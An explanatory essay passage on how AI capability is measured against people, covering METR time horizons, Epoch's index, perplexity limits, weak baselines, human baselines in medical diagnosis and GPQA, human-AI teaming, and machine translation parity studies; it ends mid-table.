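A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

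For GPT-5 that length was 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 worked on them, and GPT-5 usually finished them several times faster than a person. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure does not mean that it could do every two-hour task. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the answers.

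As models improved, METR ran short of tasks hard enough to test them. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that it estimated would take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those. The next month it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the benchmark being nearly saturated. By May METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

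In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours.

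### Why one graph is straight and the other curves upward

A graph of the Capabilities Index over time looks like a gentle straight line, and a graph of time horizons looks like an explosion. Yet the two measures use almost the same equation. METR's version is

chance of success = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. The place that capability, *C*, occupies in Epoch's equation belongs here to the logarithm of the horizon. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the horizon doubles. If a model's ability rises by equal steps, the index therefore rises by equal steps too, while the horizon goes from one hour to two, four, eight and sixteen.

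When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The rule holds fairly well for pairs of models.

| Step | Gain in index points | Growth in horizon by the five-point rule | Growth METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 27 times | 25 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 5.0 | 2 times | 2.5 times |

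Epoch derived the rule from models of about GPT-5's time and earlier, so only the Claude row tests it on newer models, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Still, a skeptic who cites the straight line and a booster who cites the exponential are citing approximately the same result.

Which graph is fairer depends on whether equal numbers of hours or doublings count as equal progress. Lewis argues against measuring progress in hours. METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, at 719. If each minute were an equal amount of capability, that one update would have added more than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that would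 take an untrained adult months of study, but few would say the student is a thousand times more capable.

METR has good empirical grounds for drawing an exponential, which fit the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That fit supports a forecast of the length of tasks next year's models can complete. It doesn't show whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as good, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of a professional's ordinary work.

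Measuring progress in minutes rather than doublings also changes which of OpenAI's two big jumps was larger. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. In doublings, the later jump was slightly smaller, 4.6 against 5.2. In minutes, it was about 25 times as large, because GPT-3's horizon was about nine seconds and GPT-4's was under six minutes. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the later jump was possibly twice as large as the earlier one.

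Even doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in this easier range.

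The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the person failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as one working week could then be about two days or more than two weeks. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time would be wrong as well.

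### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Reasoning models appeared around the same time, and companies were putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A booster can reasonably interpret the acceleration as the result of a new method.

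Lewis proposes that the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The new benchmarks were also about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones, so the same gain in ability raises scores more. If the index doesn't fully correct for these changes, steady progress will look faster from 2024.

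METR's suite may have a similar break between two kinds of task. The easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions, and most of the rest require many steps in a row. If a model completes each step 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a ten-step task 35% of the time. Raising its success on each step to 95% adds only 5 points to its score on single-action tasks but 25 points on ten-step tasks, which it will now complete 60% of the time. METR's trend bends upward at about the point where models can already do the single actions and further gains come from longer tasks.

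The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Epoch looked for the acceleration in three other series and found it in METR-style time horizons and a set of math benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Lewis notes that WeirdML is less steep, as the explanation requires, but calls the case far from conclusive because a real acceleration could produce the same results. The fast growth since then doesn't show which explanation is right, because researchers have used the steeper tests for all the newer models. *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that the tenfold annual pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

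A more recent claim has the same weakness. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on the AECI, an index Anthropic uses, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably drove much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

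These trends also depend on which tasks were selected and cover only those kinds of work. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite with more tasks of this kind would have produced a lower horizon and perhaps a slower trend.

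### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate. Such limits need a scale, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options.

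Perplexity avoids some of the trouble with benchmarks. Nobody has to decide how many hard problems to include, and scores do not bunch up near 100%. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how much it can usefully do. Lewis compares such measures to human reaction time, which researchers can measure precisely. Reaction time correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. Similarly, a fall in perplexity from 8 to 7 might bring a large gain in useful ability or hardly any.

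Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model better at them without improving its prediction of ordinary text. If reinforcement learning did cause the acceleration of 2024, a perplexity limit would not cover one of the main sources of recent progress.

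### New methods that beat badly tuned old ones

All of these comparisons assume that the older system got a fair test. In academic research it often did not, and a field can then report a long series of gains without making any real progress. Suppose a good search engine scores 0.30 on a standard test, but researchers keep comparing their ideas with a poor one that scores 0.20. Ten papers could each report a 10% improvement, from 0.20 to 0.22, and the field would still have nothing better than the engine that scores 0.30.

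In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong and colleagues compared search results published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008 with the scores of the systems that had originally competed on the same test collections. The baselines in the conference papers were often worse than the median original competitor. Only a handful of the new results beat the best original automatic system, and Armstrong and colleagues saw little evidence that search had improved over the decade.

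Ten years later, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films. Their paper, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, reports that they could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Once tuned, simple older methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

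McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 fluid dynamics articles claiming that machine learning had outperformed a standard numerical method. In 2024 they reported that 60 of the 76, or 79%, had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning answer with a slow, highly accurate conventional one, when the conventional method could also have given a rough answer quickly. The other 16 claims rested on a fair comparison. The 60 claims with weak baselines are unsupported, though some of the improvements may be real.

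The audit of papers on graph machine learning shows that the problem persists in 2026. Comparisons of large language models can suffer from a subtler form of it, because a model's score depends partly on the software that gives it tools and manages its work. METR chooses and adjusts this software for each new model, using a separate set of practice tasks, so that avoidable failures do not lower the score. An older model might do better with today's software than it did when METR first tested it. METR would have to rerun the older models with it to find out how much of the growth in time horizons comes from the models alone.

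## Controlled tests against people: who they are and what they may use

Researchers who compare a new model with an old one can often rerun the old one. To compare a model with people, they have to recruit participants, get them to try hard, and decide how much time to allow and what participants may look up. All of these affect the human score, sometimes enough to change whether the model or the people score higher.

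### What goes into a human baseline

A company testing whether its chatbot answers tax questions better than people could compare it with passers-by, accounting students or experienced tax advisers. The chatbot might beat the passers-by and lose to the advisers, and the company could describe either result as a comparison with humans. The people used in published tests vary as widely. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, uses people with a high-school level of knowledge, while OpenAI's GDPval, a test of paid work, uses professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The choice of graders also matters, since professional translators and untrained raters can disagree about the same translation.

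SimpleBench's human score of 83.7% comes from nine participants. Its team once claimed on the website that people outperformed every model, including the top scorer, Claude Fable (81.9%), but has since crossed that claim out. The 1.8-point lead was always weak evidence for it. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the true average for people like the participants could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%.

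Pay and motivation can affect human performance as much as skill does. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) examines a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT 3.5 with doctors who answer questions on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the doctors' answers. Collins found in the study's data that the doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One doctor told a person worried about cancer, "I would advise stop googling." The same doctors would presumably write more for a paying patient. Collins also notes that people who debate whether AI should replace doctors tend to picture an ideal doctor rather than the ones patients actually see. The forum's curt replies are the right baseline for someone whose only alternative to ChatGPT is the forum.

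A time limit can reverse the result. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Agents can now sustain much longer tasks, so the point at which experts overtake them has probably moved, but a short test still favors whichever side works faster.

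Evaluators disagree about which tools people may use because they have different ideas of fairness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI. However, people seldom work under those conditions. A doctor who can only type questions into a chat window has the same information as the AI, but cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague. Identical conditions suit a researcher comparing abilities, but a hospital deciding what to buy needs to know how its doctors perform when they work as usual.

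Someone then has to reduce many people's results to one number, such as the average, the best individual's score or a team's score. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for AI developers, accepts the average or the same measure the developer used for the model. It asks developers to justify any other choice and to state what resources the participants could use.

*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines against a checklist for how researchers design, carry out and report them. It concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the main faults: samples that are small or made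 up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models that answered different questions, and no estimate of uncertainty.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system against doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients in a simulation, shows how much these choices matter because doctors attempted the same kind of case with and without reference materials.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the simulation from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. It invents plausible results for tests that are missing from the file, because in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had been a clue that a test was irrelevant.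 Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because even a diagnosis graded 4 would lead to nearly the same treatment as the right one.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

For the human baseline, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The researchers barred them from using search engines, chatbots and other online sources. The published cases are on the internet, and some search engines display AI-written summaries,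 so a doctor who searched online might have found the answer or gotten it from another AI.

These doctors diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly, and their visits and tests cost $2,963 on average. A version of MAI-DxO that used OpenAI's o3 model got 79.9% right for about $2,400. The most accurate version, which ran several panels and combined their conclusions, got 85.5% right for $7,184. The best doctor got 41% right, less than the 49.3% that GPT-4o got without a panel.

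The AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. Romero and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a fault, though here it probably made the gap look smaller, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them.

Margondai and colleagues criticized the preprint for denying the doctors search engines and help from colleagues, among other things. A later study of the system, published in Science in October 2026, addresses the complaint about search engines but not the one about colleagues. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives separate scores for doctors without references and doctors who had textbooks and web search. The study also added more typical cases from US emergency departments.

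| Test | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Difference | Ratio | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% | 60 points | 4.0 | 75% |
| 2026, hard cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 points | 3.8 | 78% |
| 2026, hard cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 47 points | 2.3 | 73% |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 points | 1.7 | 62% |

Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points and closed a little under a quarter of the gap. The ratio of MAI-DxO's score to the doctors' fell much further, from 3.8 to 2.3, so a journalist who reports ratios can choose between two very different headlines. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, used "more than twice as accurate". 박 led with 3.7 times, and the article's subheading applied that figure to emergencies, where the ratio was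 1.7. References made little difference to the share of errors removed, because the doctors still missed 64% of the hard cases and MAI-DxO missed 17%.

The gap remains large on every row, so the ban on references doesn't explain it. The choice of doctors is a bigger question, because general practitioners refer patients like these to specialists, and neither study compared the system with specialists or teams. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that the doctors in the 2026 study worked individually. Nori and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether it is fairer to compare such an AI with an individual or a whole hospital team.

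If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of solving a case, at least one of them would solve about 67% of the cases. A real team of five generalists would do worse, because doctors tend to find the same cases hard and because the team would have to recognize which member was right. A team with the relevant specialist might do considerably better. Neither study reports how such teams perform, so the results support the claim that the AI is better than a generalist working alone but leave open whether it is better than a hospital.

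Microsoft's panel deserves only part of the credit for beating the doctors. In the 2025 study, o3 got 78.6% right without the panel and 81.9% with a panel that had no budget limit. The panel helped more by cutting the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. According to Сизов, stronger underlying models also account for much of the improvement in the 2026 study, whose best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

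The journal cases used in the simulation include no healthy people and nobody with a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the 2026 study also did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

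A separate study from that hospital and Harvard Medical School, published in Science in April 2026, included real emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care. This makes it less likely that AI's advantage is limited to a journal's collection of puzzles, although doctors had already treated the patients in these cases.

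### Which experts count as "expert level"

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the people were specialists, but there is more than one figure for expert performance. Margondai and colleagues report that experts with PhD-level training scored 65% when the benchmark was built in late 2023. Discounting mistakes that the experts later identified raises their score to 74%. The best model at the time scored 39%. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, Romero and colleagues put the experts' average at about 70%.

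A model that scored 70% on the full set would have beaten the experts' raw score but not their corrected one. The corrected score is closer to what a careful expert could do with time to check, while the raw score is closer to what the experts did during the test. Models make careless mistakes too, so an evaluator who corrects for the experts' mistakes should consider whether to do the same for the model's.

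The 65% is also an average over people who answered questions in their own fields. A chemist who took the whole exam, including physics, would probably score well below it. A model that scores 65% in every subject therefore does as well as a group of specialists. In the medical studies, by contrast, generalists faced cases from every specialty.

Within about a year of GPQA's release, reasoning models had passed the whole range of expert scores. The choice of experts therefore affected when AI reached expert level on these questions, but by 2026 AI had reached it whichever experts were used.

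### Comparing systems with the general population

Romero and colleagues want to replace one-off human samples with a single scale for all of humanity. They define the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population, *p*, who would answer it correctly:

level = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*).

If the base *B* is 10, a question that half of humanity can answer is at level 0.3, one that a tenth can answer is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can answer is at level 3. An AI system gets a level for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and a reader can convert each level into a share of people.

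No one has given a reasoning test to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p* with a language model. They start with questions from existing tests, such as the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. For each question, they give the model the wording, a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly. They also describe the world's population and have the model estimate how many people in the world would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language and for what adults forget after they leave school.

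To check the method, they gave the model results for a subgroup, such as one age band, and compared its estimate for the full sample with the real figure. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the estimates mostly preserved the order of difficulty. But everyone in the full sample took the test, so the check cannot show whether the model is right about, say, a retired farmer who left school at 12 and has never seen a multiple-choice question. The model's training data may also have included published PISA results, which would make it look better at this than it is.

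Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of one percentage point hardly matters for a question that half of humanity can answer but matters a lot for one that few people can. If the true share is 1% and the model estimates 2%, the question drops from level 2 to level 1.7, and the estimated number of people who can answer it doubles. The average error in percentage points can therefore be low even when errors are large at the top of the scale, the part relevant to claims about superhuman ability. School tests also contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer, so the highest levels depend on extrapolation.

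The method is more convincing for broad contrasts than for precise claims such as "this model reasons better than 99.99% of humanity." For example, Romero and colleagues find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities, and moderate errors in *p* would not necessarily overturn that finding.

Burnell and colleagues would instead use real people as the baseline, testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. They would divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, while one below the median on even a single faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

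This proposal avoids guessing how untested people would perform, but it costs more and is less informative at the extremes. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are above the 99th percentile, and few or none may be among the world's best at anything. The education requirement also makes the sample harder to beat. A system that beats 50% of this sample would probably beat a larger share of all adults, many of whom never finished secondary school. So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems.

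### Peak performance and reliable performance

All of these scores are averages over questions, so they don't show whether a system gets the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%.

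In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistent score, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most forgiving measure and the strictest ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

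Which of these scores is relevant depends on how serious a mistake would be and who will catch it. A mathematician whose software can check proofs automatically can ask a model for 100 attempts and keep the one that works, so the relevant score is peak performance. A company that wants a model to read invoices unattended has no such check. If the model is 97% accurate per invoice and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The company could therefore call the model unusable even if the mathematician calls it superhuman.

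Kelly and colleagues chose questions that make models look bad. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if reviewers thought the failure would look absurd. The New England Journal of Medicine's cases are slanted the other way, because the journal picks them partly for being hard for doctors. A skeptic who cites the coffee mugs and a booster who cites the 83% are both relying on questions selected for being hard for one side. Neither set shows how well people or AI perform on average over a normal day's work.

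People also make mistakes on easy questions. SimpleBench's nine participants missed about one question in six, although the test requires only high-school knowledge. To show that people are more reliable than AI, researchers would have to score both under the same rule, with the same variants and repetitions, but people would get bored answering so many similar questions.

### People working with AI

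Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should more often test people and AI as teammates rather than rivals, and measure how much better a person does with AI than without it. They worry that if every benchmark rewards a system for beating a person working alone, developers will make replacements for people and neglect abilities that help a partner, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They also propose measuring what people learn from the work and whether people feel in control of it.

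The score of an AI working alone is a poor guide to how well a person and the AI will do together. Suppose a doctor with references solves 36 of 100 hard cases, and an AI solves the same 36 plus 47 more. If the doctor accepts the AI's diagnosis in half of those 47 and is never misled by it, the pair will solve about 60, far more than the doctor alone but far fewer than the AI's 83. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which making an AI more accurate could lower the team's performance, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

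Experiments have found both that people working with AI can outperform either alone and that they can do worse than the stronger partner. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment on assessing medical evidence in which people and AI together reached accuracies of 89% to 96%, better than either alone. Margondai and colleagues conclude that simply combining people with AI often gives worse results than the stronger partner would get alone, but the largest review they rely on covers experiments that mostly used older and simpler systems. Whether a team beats its best member has to be tested for each task, and results with today's models may differ from those of a few years ago.

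The main practical objection is that a trial with people takes recruitment, ethical approval and money, while a developer can run a new model through a fixed set of questions overnight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap standalone tests for early screening, AI-simulated users for design work, and real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety. Much the same doubt applies to Romero's estimates of humanity.

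They would also keep standalone tests for systems that have to perform on their own, such as self-driving cars. A hospital that wants to give its doctors an AI assistant should compare doctors who have it with doctors who have their usual references. A clinic with no doctor to spare may care more about how well the AI does alone and what happens to patients who would otherwise see nobody.

### The case against using people as the yardstick

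In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to treating human ability as the goal at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Programs that play far better are not especially hard to write, so in their view the game is easy and people are bad at it. By the same reasoning, a program that beats a person at some task may have done something difficult, or the task may be one of the many that people do poorly.

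A human baseline also can't be used to judge performance on useful tasks that no person can do. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, including ones beyond human reach. Progress would then remain measurable after a system has passed every human expert, when comparison with people no longer distinguishes a good system from a better one. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, so programmers compare them with each other.

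But the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", still depends on comparison with people. They define it partly as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, so someone would have to measure humans to know whether a system had met it. Their argument is strongest against using "human level" as the field's goal or as a measure of how hard a task is. It applies much less to a patient choosing between a doctor and a program, who needs to know which is more likely to be right, not how hard the diagnosis is.

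## Blind ratings of machine and human translation

Researchers have compared machines with people in translation for longer than in almost any other task. A program and a translator receive the same text, and raters can score the results without knowing which came from the machine. This stops them from marking down a translation because they know a machine wrote it. But someone still has to choose the raters, the texts, how much text the raters see at once, and the human translation used for comparison. When other researchers made different choices, they did not reproduce the field's most famous result.

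### Google's 60% improvement

Until 2016, Google Translate used phrase-based translation, which finds likely translations for short runs of words and joins them. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) introduced a neural network that reads the whole sentence before translating it. Google reported that the network made roughly 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based system.

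Google calculated this figure from human ratings, not by counting errors. For each pair of languages, it took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Raters fluent in both languages saw translations by the old system, the new system and a person, and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Google then divided the new system's gain over the old one by the gap between the old system's score and the human score. For Chinese to English, the gain was 0.569 points and the gap was 0.942, which gives 60%.

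| Languages | Old system | New system | Human | Gap to human closed, per Google | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

An "error" in the 60% figure is therefore a shortfall from the human translation. Measured against a perfect score instead, the new system removed between a quarter and a half of the shortfall. Google's formula also reports a larger improvement when the human translations are rated lower. If the French-to-English translators had scored 5.35 instead of 5.404, the new system would have closed 98% of the gap with exactly the same translations.

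The human translations scored only about 5 out of 6. Google suggested this was because some sentences were ambiguous, raters used the scale differently, and the translators varied in skill. It concluded that its system approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some test sets, but conceded that the sentences were relatively simple and that raters saw them in isolation. The evidence for the gain over the phrase-based system is much stronger, since the gain appeared in all six language directions Google tested.

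### What Microsoft meant by human parity

Eighteen months later, Microsoft went further with *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). The paper tested a new system on news stories from the 2017 common test at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. The system's average was within a point of the average for professional translators and well above the average for a second set of human translations, which Microsoft described as crowd-sourced and non-professional.

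The company's intuitive definition was that a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. It then turned this into a statistical test, in which a machine achieves human parity on a set of texts if its translations' scores do not differ significantly from those of the human translations.

This definition makes parity the default result, because a study too small or too noisy to detect a difference will report parity. Suppose the true averages are 70 for a translator's work and 68 for a machine's, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25. With 200 ratings of each, a gap must be about five points to be statistically significant, so the study will probably report parity. With 10,000 ratings of each, a gap of 0.7 points is enough. Inattentive raters have the same effect as a small sample. A stricter test would set a margin in advance,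 say one point, and require evidence that the true gap is smaller than that.

### Three changes that reversed the verdict

Microsoft published its translations, so others could rate them again. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators to choose between the machine translation and the professional human one. Some saw single sentences and others saw whole documents.

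On single sentences, the raters preferred the machine's version for adequacy (how well it keeps the meaning) in 50% of comparisons and the human version in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole documents, they preferred the human version for adequacy by 52% to 37%, which was statistically significant. They preferred the human version for fluency in both cases, by 51% to 32% on sentences and by a wider margin, 50% to 22%, on documents.

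The machine, the human translations and the type of rater stayed the same, so the reversal on adequacy came from the amount of text raters saw. A system that translates each sentence separately can give a company two different names in consecutive sentences, or turn a woman into a man halfway through a story, even though each sentence looks fine alone. Läubli and colleagues concluded that machines had become good enough for such mistakes to decide how they compared with human translators.

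Toral and colleagues (2018) reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the "Chinese" news sentences in the test had started out in English and been translated into Chinese for an earlier test. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original's structure, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. Raters preferred the human translations by a significant margin for sentences that Chinese journalists had written, but the difference was not significant for the rest. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human translations from the machine's.

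Several of the critics then co-wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's, and that the verdict depended on who the raters were, what context they saw and how the human translations had been made.

A third change was to the metric. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) rescored the leading entries from WMT 2020. Crowd workers had originally given each translation an overall score. For the rescoring, professional translators read whole documents and marked every error, with one penalty point for most minor errors and five for a major one. From English to German, three human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 points per segment, while the best machine translation averaged 2.02. From Chinese to English, two human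 translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine translation averaged 5.03. The crowd workers had rated one of those two human translations below most of the machine translations.

These studies showed that the parity finding held only for single sentences, many of them easy, and for raters who missed errors that a professional would catch. None of them found that the machine translations were bad. Even when rating whole documents, Läubli's translators preferred Microsoft's output for adequacy more than a third of the time.

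### Human translators as entrants at WMT

WMT has since adopted most of these recommendations. Its raters see documents, and its source texts are originals, not translations. It also enters a human translation in the contest alongside the machines. In 2024, the human version was in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. (Entries are in the same group when the ratings cannot reliably separate them.)

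*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one system did significantly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall. For most pairs, raters marked minor and major errors in a passage, then scored it from 0 to 100.

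| Translation from English into | Human | Best system | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
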